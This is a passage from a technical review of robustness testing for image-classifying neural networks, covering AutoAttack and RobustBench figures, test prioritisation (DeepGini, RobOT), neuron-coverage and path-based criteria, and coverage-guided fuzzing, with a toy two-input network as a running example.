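For the PGD-trained network, the three gradient attacks give very similar results and the black-box search does worse, as expected. In the last row, the black-box search does better than all the other attacks, and FAB finds no adversarial examples. The network in that row has an activation function that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, which makes its gradients unreliable.

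Across 49 networks from recent papers, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the papers reported for all but one, where its figure was 0.03 points higher. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 of the networks and more than 30 for eight. Many of the defences had been tested with PGD. Of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the score-ratio version of APGD was the most dependable and was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while the cross-entropy version was once 89 points behind.

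Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. The robust accuracy measured with it is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

### Robust accuracy on a public leaderboard

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and a network's figure is corrected when someone finds a better attack. On 2 April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network for an L∞ budget of 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unperturbed images. Its training data included 300 million synthetic images. The PGD-trained network of 2018 has 44.04% robust accuracy. The newest entries date from 2024, so the leaderboard may not reflect later progress.

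The corrections change even the top of the ranking. MeanSparse is a method that suppresses small variations in the activations of a network that is already robust. Applied to the leading network, it scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. But an attack that replaces the suppression step with a smoother function when computing gradients lowers the score to 73.10%. A second MeanSparse network falls from 72.08% to 68.94%. Both scores are then below those of the networks they were built from, so the apparent improvement probably came from a weakness in the test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks the same networks by their AutoAttack scores and therefore names MeanSparse as the most robust.

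For the k-winners-take-all network in the table above, running two of AutoAttack's attacks with more restarts reduced the 18.5% to 7.4%. Another entry dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added perturbations computed on the network it was derived from.

Bunzel mainly studies how much ordinary accuracy networks lose when they are made robust. The 98 networks he took from this leaderboard average 53.4% robust accuracy and 87.5% accuracy on unperturbed pictures, the latter 7.6 points below what ordinary training achieves with the same or a similar architecture.

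All these figures depend heavily on the perturbation budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small architecture trained with PGD had an AutoAttack accuracy of 47.0% at 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

### Ranking tests by uncertainty

An attack knows the right class because it starts from a labelled seed. Testers often have the opposite problem, with thousands of unlabelled inputs and enough money to label a few hundred. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed labelling first the inputs about which the network is least certain. Their score is

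ξ(x) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²),

where the p's are the softmax probabilities. If one drew two classes at random from these probabilities, ξ is the chance that they would differ. It is zero when the network gives one class all the probability, and highest when all classes are equally likely. Probabilities of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) give 0.64, while (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) gives 0.34, so the tester would label the first of these inputs before the second.

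Feng and colleagues ranked the 10,000 MNIST test digits for a small network and measured how early the misclassified ones appeared. Their score ranges from 0, when all the misclassified digits come last, to 1, when they all come first, and a random order averages 0.5. DeepGini scored 0.984 and took less than half a second once the network had run. The best ranking based on neuron coverage, an alternative signal, scored 0.658.

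Ranking inputs by ξ can put failures too low, because a network can be wrong and certain. At (0.99, 0.98), the two-input network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.72, so ξ is 0.40. At the seed (0.6, 0.5), where the network is right, ξ is 0.50. A tester who followed the ranking would label the correct seed before the failure. An input misclassified with 97.6% confidence, the average for the FGSM digits above, has a ξ below 0.05. This did little harm in Feng and colleagues' experiment, where DeepGini scored 0.991 after they mixed about 40,000 attacked digits into the test set. ξ also depends on softmax in the same way as cross-entropy does. In the rescaled two-input network, ξ rounds to zero at the seed and at most other inputs, so it can't rank them.

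### Testing in order to retrain

A programmer can fix a bug directly, but a tester who finds a failure in a neural network usually adds the input to the training data and retrains, which may not make the network more robust. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *RobOT* that a test should count as valuable only if retraining on it makes the network more robust. Their method repeatedly generates tests, retrains the network on them, and measures robust accuracy on a separate set of attacked inputs. It stops when this accuracy reaches the user's target or the testing budget runs out.

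They propose two ways to value a test. The *zero-order loss* is simply the loss of the perturbed input, given the seed's label. It is hard to compare across seeds, because a high loss is much easier to reach from some than from others. The *first-order loss* (FOL) instead estimates how much higher the loss could still go within the budget. If g is the gradient of the loss at the perturbed input x, and x₀ is the seed, then for an L∞ budget

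FOL(x) = ε · (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) − (x − x₀) · g.

In the two-input network with ε = 0.03, FOL is 0.057 at the seed and zero at (0.57, 0.53), where neither input can move further in the harmful direction. A low value should therefore mean that the search has found about the worst input near that seed.

For L2 budgets, Wang and colleagues give a shorter formula, ε‖g‖₂, but its derivation wrongly assumes that every permitted input is within ε of the test input, rather than within ε of the seed, so the second term is missing. With an L2 budget of 0.04, the two-input network's loss is highest near (0.587, 0.538), and FOL should be zero there. The printed formula gives 0.064, slightly more than it gives at the seed. If the experiments used this formula, FOL mostly measured how steep the loss was. That would still fit one of the paper's main findings, that attacked inputs have lower FOL on more robust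 networks, because such networks tend to have flatter losses.

Even the correct formula for FOL can mislead when gradients vanish. In the rescaled network, FOL is zero at the seed, even though the search has not begun. *Auto-ART* applies a threshold to the size of the gradient when it screens for masked gradients.

RobOT uses first-order loss (FOL) to select and generate tests. One selection strategy divides the range of FOL values into equal sections and draws the same number of tests from each. The other takes half the tests from the top of the range and half from the bottom, which mixes weak and strong attacks.

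RobOT generates tests with the usual loop, known as *fuzzing*, and reuses promising results as new seeds. Each step follows the gradient of an objective that rewards a lower probability for the original class, higher probabilities for its closest rivals, and a higher FOL. The fuzzer keeps an altered input if its FOL is the highest so far or close to zero, and adds it to the tests if the predicted class has changed. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) notes that RobOT allows only a short fuzzing time and three iterations per input, to limit the number of tests and so protect accuracy on ordinary inputs.

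Wang and colleagues tested RobOT on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10, with one network for each. They generated tests with FGSM, PGD and three coverage-guided tools, then retrained each network on 1% to 10% of the tests, selected by RobOT or DeepGini. They report that RobOT increased robustness by 67.02%, which they describe as 50.65% higher than DeepGini. The 50.65% appears to be a relative difference, which would put DeepGini's increase at about 44%. RobOT's advantage varied from 30% to 85% depending on how they generated the tests.

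The fuzzing experiment is better evidence that the choice of tests matters. In the same amount of time, RobOT's fuzzer produced about 7,900 flips on average, while ADAPT, a coverage-guided tool, produced about 10,500. Retraining on RobOT's smaller set improved robustness by 39.7%, compared with 24.8% for ADAPT's set.

The weak point is the scoring, which measures robustness as accuracy on 20,000 attacked inputs, half from FGSM and half from ten-step PGD. Some of the networks had been retrained on inputs from the same two attacks with the same settings, which favours them. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM step was 0.01, about a third of RobustBench's budget. Wang and colleagues also leave unclear whether they attacked each retrained network afresh. Their definition requires this, but they describe composing one validation set per dataset. If they made that set once, from the original network, the scores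 measure only resistance to perturbations designed for that network. These figures are not comparable with AutoAttack results. The comparison with DeepGini is fairer because both methods were scored on the same test, but it doesn't show whether either makes a network more reliable in use.

### Many flips from one weakness

A tester cannot tell from loss or uncertainty whether two failures have the same cause. Every failure of the two-input network comes from the neuron h3, so PGD could find a thousand of them along the wedge, each from a different seed, and reveal only one fault. DeepGini has a similar problem because it gives near-copies of an uncertain input nearly the same score and so ranks them together at the top of the list.

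RobOT multiplies each fuzzing step by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5 to avoid duplicates. The resulting inputs differ but can still expose the same weakness. Tests selected from across the FOL range can also expose the same weakness, because one faulty neuron can cause both mild and severe errors.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that retraining on gradient attacks leaves other weaknesses in place. They tested networks retrained on FGSM and PGD inputs against inputs from the three coverage-guided tools. Accuracy was on average 19 to 26 percentage points lower than on attacked inputs. The CIFAR-10 network retrained with RobOT's best selection classified only 25% of DeepXplore's inputs correctly. They conclude that retraining needs more diverse tests than attacks alone provide. Neuron coverage was an early attempt to provide that diversity by rewarding inputs that activate neurons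 no earlier test had activated.

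## Choosing perturbations by neuron coverage

Programmers have long judged a set of tests by its *code coverage*, the share of the program that the tests run. Suppose a program crashes only when its input equals one particular 32-bit number. A random test has about one chance in four billion of hitting that number, but a coverage report shows that one branch of the program has never run. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) notes that a European space standard requires tests to execute every statement of software at two levels of criticality.

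*DeepXplore* adapted code coverage to neural networks in 2017 by counting activated neurons instead of executed statements. Pei and colleagues argue that each neuron tends to learn its own feature of the input, so a neuron that no test has activated resembles a line of code that no test has run.

### Neuron coverage

For a set of tests T and an activation threshold t, *neuron coverage* is

NC(T) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test in T) / (number of neurons).

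The formula printed in the paper requires every test to activate the neuron, but the surrounding text makes clear that one is enough.

Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of fifteen networks. The inputs executed every line of code but activated at most 33% of the neurons in any network, and only 0.3% in a large image classifier. For this measurement, the researchers rescaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 and counted a neuron as activated if its output exceeded 0.75. Even the full MNIST test set of 10,000 digits activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons, depending on the network.

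To check that neurons correspond to something like rules, they compared pairs of digits in a network of 268 neurons. Each digit activated about 84 neurons. Two digits of the same class shared 74 of these on average, and two of different classes shared 46. So activation depends on the class, but a network's errors on one class may involve the same neurons as its correct answers.

In the two-input network, tests can cover every hidden neuron and still miss a failure. With a threshold of 0, the seed (0.6, 0.5) activates h1 and h3, and the input (0.1, 0.9), which the network correctly assigns to class B, activates h2. These two tests cover all three hidden neurons, and the network passes both. The failing input (0.57, 0.53) activates h1 and h3 again, so it adds nothing to coverage. The network fails on this input because h3 is more than twice as large as h1, but neuron coverage doesn't measure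 how large an activation is once it passes the threshold.

Pei and colleagues' own example of the red-nosed clown has the same problem. An ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron and a red car activates the "red" neuron. These two images cover both neurons, but the tester has never tried a red nose, the combination that causes the error.

### How DeepXplore generates tests

DeepXplore combines neuron coverage with differential testing. It starts from an unlabelled seed that several networks all assign to the same class c, picks one network j at random, and changes the input to raise

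obj(x) = Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x).

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of a neuron n that no test has yet activated. Raising the sum keeps the other networks on class c, the second term pushes network j away from it, and the last term pushes neuron n toward activation. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among these terms.

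In each round, DeepXplore computes the gradient of this objective with respect to the input, adjusts the gradient so that the change stays realistic, multiplies it by a step size s, and adds the result to the input. When the networks disagree, DeepXplore saves the input as a test, records which neurons it activated, and moves on to the next seed.

The two-input network can serve as network j, with the version without h3 as its partner. At the seed, they assign class A probabilities of 0.525 and 0.550, respectively. With λ₁ = 1, the gradient of the disagreement terms is about (0.246, 0.253), so DeepXplore raises both inputs by nearly the same amount. The gap between the inputs hardly changes, but their sum grows, and so does h3. By the time the inputs reach about (0.66, 0.56), network j predicts B, while its partner still predicts the correct class, A.

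The coverage term doesn't help here because the only unused neuron, h2, outputs zero everywhere near the seed, so its gradient is zero too. Using h2's value before the activation function wouldn't help either, because DeepXplore would then push x2 above x1, where B is the right answer.

Three kinds of constraint keep generated pictures plausible:

- *Lighting*: every pixel changes by the same amount. The average of the gradient determines whether the picture gets lighter or darker.
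- *Occlusion*: only the pixels inside one small rectangle change, as if something had covered part of the lens.
- *Dirt*: many tiny patches change, and they can only get darker.

For Android malware, DeepXplore can add entries to the file that declares an app's permissions and components but cannot remove any, so the app should still work. The resulting inputs may still not be realistic enough to be valid tests.

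### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on three networks for each of five tasks, with 2,000 seeds per network. It found between 789 and 1,253 disagreements for each detector of malicious PDF files, at least 1,969 for each classifier of ImageNet photographs, and 2,000 for each Android malware detector. A laptop took about a second on average to find each disagreement. DeepXplore's tests also achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly chosen inputs, and 33.2% higher than adversarial examples.

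DeepXplore reached 100% coverage on the MNIST networks with only nine seeds in about seven seconds. That figure excludes the fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. The researchers excluded these layers for the image and driving networks because some neurons in them are very hard to activate.

Disagreements are harder to find when the networks are alike. The researchers trained two copies of a digit-recognition network on data that differed by a single image and found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the training data differed by 10,000 images, finding a disagreement took 257 steps on average.

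To isolate the effect of the coverage term, Pei and colleagues compared λ₂ = 0 with λ₂ = 1 in three runs on MNIST. Turning the term on raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They consider this a good trade because the tests became 7% to 30% more diverse. However, they measured diversity as the average distance between a generated picture and its seed, and in this experiment they allowed only the lighting to change. The increase in diversity therefore means that the pictures were lightened or darkened more, which doesn't show that the tests exposed a wider range of weaknesses.

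Adding 100 of the generated inputs to the training data of three digit-recognition networks improved accuracy by 1% to 3% more than adding random or adversarial inputs did. The researchers also trained one network on correctly labelled data and another on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled 1. They generated inputs that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the training images most similar to these inputs. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled digits.

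### Dividing up a neuron's range

Full neuron coverage can be too easy to reach. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few ordinary training inputs may be enough. DeepGauge therefore records how strongly each neuron responds. It first runs the training data through the network and notes the lowest and highest output of each neuron, low_n and high_n. For a network of N neurons, its main criteria are:

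- *k-multisection coverage*: divide the range from low_n to high_n into k equal sections. Coverage is the share of all k × N sections that at least one test hits.
- *Boundary coverage*: each neuron has two regions outside its training range, one below low_n and one above high_n. Coverage is the share of these 2N regions that the tests reach. *Strong activation coverage* counts only the upper ones.
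- *Top-k coverage*: the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

In the two-input network, each hidden neuron can range from 0 to 1, so dividing that range into 20 sections makes each 0.05 wide. Moving from the seed to the failing input lowers h1 from 0.10 to 0.04, which is in a different section, so the change can increase coverage under this criterion but not under neuron coverage. But if (0.1, 0.9) is already among the tests, its h1 of 0 has covered the lowest section, and the failing input again adds nothing. With 50 sections, the failing input would reach one new section, but the harmless input (0.63, 0.50) would reach two. Finer sections make the criterion more sensitive to every difference, including those that don't matter.

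Ma and colleagues tested the criteria by adding adversarial images to ordinary test sets. For one MNIST network, they added 10,000 digits altered by an attack that changes only a few pixels. Coverage with 10,000 sections rose from 39.7% to 52.3%, boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%, and top-1 coverage from 62.2% to 66.2%. They conclude that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects.

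The comparison is weaker than it looks, because adding tests can never lower coverage, and the attacked digits doubled the size of the test set. The results don't include a control with the same number of extra ordinary pictures. Each picture hits at most one section per neuron, so the original 5,000 ImageNet pictures could cover at most half of each neuron's 10,000 sections. Adding 5,000 attacked pictures raised that limit to 100%.

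The results for boundary coverage are more convincing because ordinary pictures rarely push neurons outside their training range. For ResNet-50, a large image classifier, adding pictures from an iterative gradient attack raised boundary coverage from 4.1% to 11.5%. Yet 10,000 digits made with Carlini and Wagner's attack left strong activation coverage unchanged on two of the three MNIST networks, so perturbations designed to cause errors need not make any neuron unusually active.

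DeepGauge also counts *top-k patterns*, the distinct combinations of the most active neurons across all layers. On the image network VGG-19, the 5,000 original pictures produced 4,999 patterns. When almost every picture counts as new, the count is no help in choosing which ones a test generator should keep.

### Criteria adapted from MC/DC

Aviation software has to meet a stricter standard, *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which NASA developed. Consider a program that acts if "a > 3 or b = 0" is true and c is not 4. MC/DC requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the decision independently. To test a > 3, the tester keeps b at a value other than 0 and c at a value other than 4, then raises a from 3 or below to above 3, which switches the decision from false to true.

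Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Each test is a pair of inputs, and the tester checks how the neurons' values change from one input to the other. A neuron "switches" if the value passed to its activation function is negative for one input and non-negative for the other.

| Criterion | Neuron in the earlier layer | Other neurons in that layer | Neuron in the next layer |
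|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Switches | Do not switch | Switches |
| Value-sign | Changes in value without switching | Do not switch | Switches |
| Sign-value | Switches | Do not switch | Changes in value without switching |
| Value-value | Changes in value without switching | Do not switch | Changes in value without switching |

The tester decides how large a change in value must be to count. Coverage is the share of all pairs of neurons in adjacent layers for which the tests include a suitable pair of inputs. The two-input network's failure resembles the value-sign case, because the predicted class changes between the seed and (0.57, 0.53) although no hidden neuron switches.

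Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage but takes many more tests. Two adjacent layers of 100 neurons contain 200 neurons and 10,000 pairs.

Sun and colleagues say that sign-sign coverage gives evidence that one neuron independently affects another, but their own worked example contradicts this. In the example, a neuron in the second layer falls from 0.4 to 0 and a neuron in the third layer falls from 0.8 to −14, so the pair counts as covered. But another second-layer neuron, with a weight of −7, rises from 0 to 2 without switching, which accounts for all of the −14. If only the first neuron had changed, the third-layer neuron would have dropped to 0, which doesn't count as a switch. MC/DC avoids this problem because its conditions are only true or false, whereas a neuron can change a great deal without switching.

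The researchers generate tests for small networks with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. A ReLU network is linear while no neuron switches on or off, so a solver can fix which neurons are on and search for the closest input that meets the criterion. For large networks, they use a gradient search, which may miss suitable inputs. On ten MNIST networks, they reached 87% to 100% sign-sign coverage, and 6% to 19% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example.

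### Surprise relative to the training data

The number of neurons an input activates is of little use for judging that input, since some inputs naturally activate more neurons than others. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, instead measure how much the network's response to an input differs from its responses to the training data. They record the activations of a chosen set of neurons as a list of numbers, the input's *activation trace*, and define surprise in two ways.

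*Likelihood-based surprise* is −log f(x), where f(x) estimates the density of training traces around the trace of x. To compute f(x), one centers a small bell curve on every training trace and averages the curves' heights at the trace of x.

*Distance-based surprise* is the ratio a/b, where a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the predicted class, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class. A high ratio means that the input is far from its predicted class compared with the gap between classes.

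Suppose the two-input network's training set contained only (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), whose hidden activations are (0.8, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0). The seed then has a distance-based surprise of 0.63. The failing input scores 0.71 because the network assigns it to class B and its activations are even farther from those of the only B example.

To compute the *surprise coverage* of a set of tests, the tester divides the range of surprise values from 0 to some upper limit into equal buckets and finds the share of buckets that contain at least one test. The tester has to choose the limit because surprise has no natural maximum. A photograph of a traffic sign would have a very high surprise value for a classifier of animal photographs, but it would be useless as a test.

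Kim and colleagues trained a simple detector to recognise attacked pictures from their surprise values alone. At best, it had a 100% chance of ranking a random attacked picture above a random ordinary one on MNIST, and a 94.5% chance on CIFAR-10. They also report that choosing retraining inputs across a wide range of surprise improved accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. The detector's success shows that these attacks leave unusual traces, but an attack designed to keep surprise low might not.

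### Scoring a whole layer

The criteria above that treat neurons separately can't detect that two neurons usually rise and fall together. If one test gives a pair of neurons the activations (0, 0) and another gives (1, 1), each neuron has been both low and high, so its own count is complete even if no test has produced (0, 1) or (1, 0). Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) make a similar objection in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* and propose *Neural Coverage* (NLC), which takes the layer as its basic unit.

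NLC uses the *covariance matrix* of a layer's activations. The diagonal entries measure how widely each neuron varies across the tests, and the other entries measure how pairs of neurons vary together. A test counts as new if it raises the score by changing this distribution, even if no neuron crosses a threshold. Yuan and colleagues also wanted a criterion without settings to tune, because they found that the results of existing criteria depend heavily on such settings. They report that NLC closely tracks the diversity of a test set and that fuzzers guided by it find more varied errors.

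In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) dispute the design. They object that the score can fall when the tester adds a test and that it depends on the order of the tests. Neither is possible with ordinary code coverage. They also question how the original experiments decided which test sets were better.

The two-input network shows how adding an input can shrink the covariances. The seed and (0.1, 0.9) have very different hidden activations, so their spread is wide. The failing input's activations are close to the seed's, so adding it moves every entry in the covariance matrix towards zero. A score based on the size of those entries would therefore fall when the only failing input is added.

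The table below shows what counts as new under each criterion, and whether the failing input qualifies when the tests already include (0.6, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9).

| Criterion | What counts as new | Is (0.57, 0.53) new? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A neuron passes the threshold for the first time | No |
| k-multisection | A neuron's output falls in an unused section of its training range | Not with 20 sections, but with 50 |
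| Boundary | A neuron's output leaves its training range in a new direction | No |
| Top-k | A neuron is among the k most active in its layer for the first time | With k = 1, only if the tie at the seed went to h1 |
| Sign-sign | One neuron switches alone in its layer, and a neuron in the next layer switches too | No |
| Surprise coverage | An input's surprise falls in an empty bucket | Yes, with ten buckets from 0 to 1 |
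| NLC | The layer's activations become more spread out or vary together more strongly | No |

Surprise coverage succeeds here partly because the example has only two training inputs. With a larger training set, many correct inputs could fall in the same bucket as the failure. Other criteria track how influential neurons connect across layers, which leads to tests based on decision paths.

### The coverage-guided fuzzing loop

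A coverage criterion only measures a set of tests. To generate new ones, *TensorFuzz* (2018) and *DeepHunter* (2018) adapt *coverage-guided fuzzing*, a technique from ordinary software testing that keeps changing inputs and builds on any change that reaches new code. For a neural network, the loop runs as follows:

1. Pick a seed from a pool, usually favouring those that have given good results.
2. Mutate it, for example with random noise, an image transformation or a gradient step.
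3. Check that the change is allowed. If it isn't, discard it or pull it back within the limits.
4. Run the network and record the activations and the predicted class.
5. If coverage has risen, add the mutated input to the pool as a new seed.
6. If the predicted class has flipped, report the input.

The two tools carry out these steps differently. TensorFuzz stores the activations of earlier inputs instead of counting neurons one by one. It uses a fast approximate search to find the stored activations closest to those of a new input, and if even the closest are far away, the new input counts as new coverage. According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), TensorFuzz favours recently added seeds, on the theory that they are more likely to lead to further coverage.

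DeepHunter picks a batch of seeds, decides how often to mutate each one, and runs all the mutated inputs through the network at once. It adds the mutated batch to the pool if the batch raises coverage. DeepHunter can use neuron coverage or DeepGauge's criteria. Its mutations are meant to leave the picture's meaning unchanged for a human viewer.

Since mutated inputs become seeds, small changes can add up. Ten mutations of 0.01 can move a pixel by 0.1, beyond a budget of 0.03. The check in step 3 must therefore compare each new input with the original seed rather than with its parent.

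The loop relies on the coverage criterion to select which mutations to develop. In the two-input network with a budget of 0.03, every permitted input activates h1 and h3, and none activates h2. Neuron coverage therefore never rises, and step 5 keeps no mutations. If the mutations are uniform random draws from the permitted square, the fuzzer is no better than random testing.

### Fuzzing in batches

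Calculating coverage has made these tools slow. Yuan and colleagues found that it took up over 80% of the running time of tests guided by existing criteria, mostly because the code looped over neurons one by one. When they rewrote the calculation as matrix operations, which graphics processors handle efficiently, it ran over 100 times faster.

Zhang and Sui (June 2026) apply the same idea to the whole fuzzing loop in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*. Their fuzzer selects, mutates, checks and runs up to 199 seeds at once as one block of numbers, with separate limits on how far each seed may change. Half of its mutations follow the gradient of the loss, and the rest are random steps or pushes towards the edge of the permitted region.

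The fuzzer also adapts the size of each step to those limits. If an input value may range from l to u, the basic step is s × (u − l), where s is a fraction such as 0.1. Suppose x1 may vary between 0.57 and 0.63, and x2 between 0.40 and 0.60. With s = 0.1, the steps are 0.006 for x1 and 0.02 for x2. A simpler version uses the average range for every value, which gives a step of 0.013 for both, too large for x1 and too small for x2. The fraction s grows each time the fuzzer returns to the same seed.

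Zhang and Sui compared their fuzzer with a version that processes one input at a time and uses a fixed step. They tested both on six networks for traffic signs and small photographs, each with 0.9 to 3.8 million parameters.

| Test set | Inputs per second, one at a time | Inputs per second, batch | Failures, one at a time | Failures, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 79.6 | 417.9 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
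| CIFAR-100 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 10.9 | 430.7 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

The batch fuzzer was 5 to 40 times faster and found about four times as many failures on the first two sets, but only 1.5 times as many on TinyImageNet. It also had much less running time, with 60 seconds per network compared with 60 seconds per seed for the slower version.

Most of the gain comes from batching. Using a separate step for each input value instead of the average step produced only 2% to 3% more failures on the first two datasets and 9% more on TinyImageNet. The main comparison doesn't include a batched fuzzer with a fixed step, so it can't show how much adaptive scaling contributes overall.

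The comparison probably exaggerates the batch fuzzer's advantage over existing tools. Zhang and Sui wrote the slower version to represent DeepHunter, whose code they could not obtain from an official source. They describe DeepHunter as running one input at a time, but the DeepHunter paper describes running mutated inputs in batches. They also report that the slower version took just over 60 seconds to find its first failure on all three sets, while the batch fuzzer took at most 1.2 seconds. Each of the slower version's runs lasted 60 seconds, so it probably recorded failures only when a run ended.

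The number of failures is also a poor measure of the number of weaknesses. At 430.7 inputs per second, the batch fuzzer generated about 25,800 inputs for TinyImageNet in its 60 seconds, and 25,274 of them (98%) counted as failures. The reward system probably explains why so many did. An input earns 10 points for activating a new neuron and 100 for a flip, and the fuzzer picks seeds in proportion to their points. Once it has found a few failures, it mostly mutates those, and a slightly altered failure usually still fails. Zhang and Sui don't report how many of the 199 original seeds led to a failure.

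Coverage can't correct this imbalance once it reaches its maximum. On the traffic signs, both versions reached 100% neuron coverage, and after that an input could be added to the pool only if it produced a flip.

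## Choosing perturbations by decision paths

A network can reach different decisions with the same neurons active, as the earlier two-input example showed. Both inputs activate h1 and h3, but the winning score comes from h1 at the seed (0.6, 0.5) and from h3 at the failing input (0.57, 0.53). Path-based methods try to record this difference, and some use it to choose perturbations.

In DeepPath, an early path-based criterion, a path is a chain of connected neurons running from layer to layer. In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) object that nobody knows how such a chain relates to the network's decision. If a chain counts as covered whenever all its neurons are active, the seed and the failing input cover the same chains, because h1 feeds the score for A and h3 feeds the score for B for both inputs. Xie and colleagues instead define a *critical decision path* as the sets of neurons, one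 set per layer, that contribute most to the score of the predicted class.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

To find a critical path, the tester needs a number for each neuron's contribution, its *relevance*. Xie and colleagues compute it with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), a method from 2015 that works backwards from the output. It starts by giving the neuron of the predicted class a relevance equal to its score, g. That neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, each of these does the same, and so on to the input. If R_{i←j} is the share that neuron j passes back to neuron i, then

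R_j = Σᵢ R_{i←j} and Rᵢ = Σ_j R_{i←j}.

Since no relevance appears or disappears on the way, the total in every layer is g.

LRP has several rules for dividing a neuron's relevance. The simplest gives each earlier neuron a share in proportion to what it added to the sum. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and its connection to j has weight w_ij, then

R_{i←j} = R_j · aᵢw_ij / Σₖ aₖw_kj.

At the seed, the score for A is 2·h1 = 0.20, so h1 receives all of it as relevance. Since h1 is x1 − x2, or 0.6 − 0.5, the next step back gives x1 a relevance of 1.2 and x2 a relevance of −1.0, which add up to 0.20. A positive relevance is evidence for the predicted class and a negative one is evidence against it. If a neuron adds a constant, as h3 does, the constant receives part of the relevance, and the relevances of the inputs no longer add up to the score.

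| Input | Predicted class | Active hidden neurons | Relevance of h1 | Relevance of h2 | Relevance of h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.50) | A | h1, h3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.57, 0.53) | B (wrong) | h1, h3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| (0.10, 0.90) | B | h2 | 0 | 1.60 | 0 |

The failing input activates the same neurons as the seed, but its path goes through h3. The path of the ordinary class-B input goes through h2. Relevance therefore shows both that the decision has changed and that the network reached B by an unusual path.

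### From paths to a coverage score

*Neuron Path Coverage* compares the path of each test input with the paths of the training data. It works as follows:

1. Compute the relevance of every neuron for each training input. In each layer, take the neurons with positive relevance, highest first, until their total exceeds a fraction α of the score. These sets form the input's α-critical path.
2. Group the training inputs by predicted class, then split each class into k clusters with similar paths.
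3. Merge the paths in each cluster. A neuron's weight is the share of the cluster's paths that include it, and the merged path keeps the neurons whose weight is above a threshold β.
4. Compare a test input's path with every merged path of the class that the network predicts for it, one layer at a time.
5. Divide the range of possible results into m buckets and record which ones the tests fill.

Suppose a layer's neurons have relevances of 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1, so the score is 10. With α = 0.7, the path contains the first two neurons, whose relevances total 8. With α = 0.9 it contains the first three, and with α = 1 it contains all four with positive relevance. A larger α therefore gives a wider path, which is less likely to omit an important neuron but more likely to overlap with the paths of other classes.

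The *structure-based* score measures how many neurons two paths have in common. In each layer, it uses the *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. For n classes and L layers,

SNPC = (number of buckets filled) / (n · k · L · m).

With ten classes, four clusters per class, five layers and 200 buckets per layer, there are 40,000 buckets. One test input can fill at most 20, one for each layer of each merged path in its predicted class.

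The *activation-based* score, ANPC, also depends on how strongly the neurons respond. In each cluster, it finds the training input whose path is most similar to the test input's, measures the distance between the two inputs' activations along the merged path, and records which bucket that distance falls into.

In the two-input network, a cluster for class B might contain ten training paths, all of which include h2 and four of which include h3. With β = 0.6, the merged path is h2 alone. The ordinary input (0.1, 0.9) has a similarity of 1 to this path, and the failing input has a similarity of 0. The lowest bucket in the printed definition starts just above 0, so the failing input would fall in no bucket and add nothing to the structure-based score. Leaving out 0 is probably an oversight, and it would rarely matter in layers with hundreds of neurons. ANPC does reflect the failure. If the closest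 training input is (0.1, 0.9), the distance is 0.8, because h2 is 0.8 for that input and 0 for the failing one.

A tester can also use a path as a warning about a single input. Xie and colleagues expect errors when an input's path resembles nothing in the training data or resembles the path of the wrong class. In the two-input network, every failure has h3 as its only critical hidden neuron. With α = 0.8, the same is true of some correctly classified inputs close to the boundary, such as (0.90, 0.95), where h3 supplies 0.85 of a score of 0.95. Over the whole unit square, three quarters of the inputs with this path are failures, compared with one twelfth of all inputs. The path is therefore a useful warning, but only if the tester knows that it is suspicious. If the training data contain enough inputs like (0.90, 0.95), one of class B's merged paths may consist of h3 alone, and the failures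 will match it perfectly.

### What happens when a path is removed

If critical neurons determine the prediction, setting their outputs to zero should change it, while zeroing the outputs of all the other neurons should not. Xie and colleagues tested both on five networks, using the training data. These are their results for α = 0.8.

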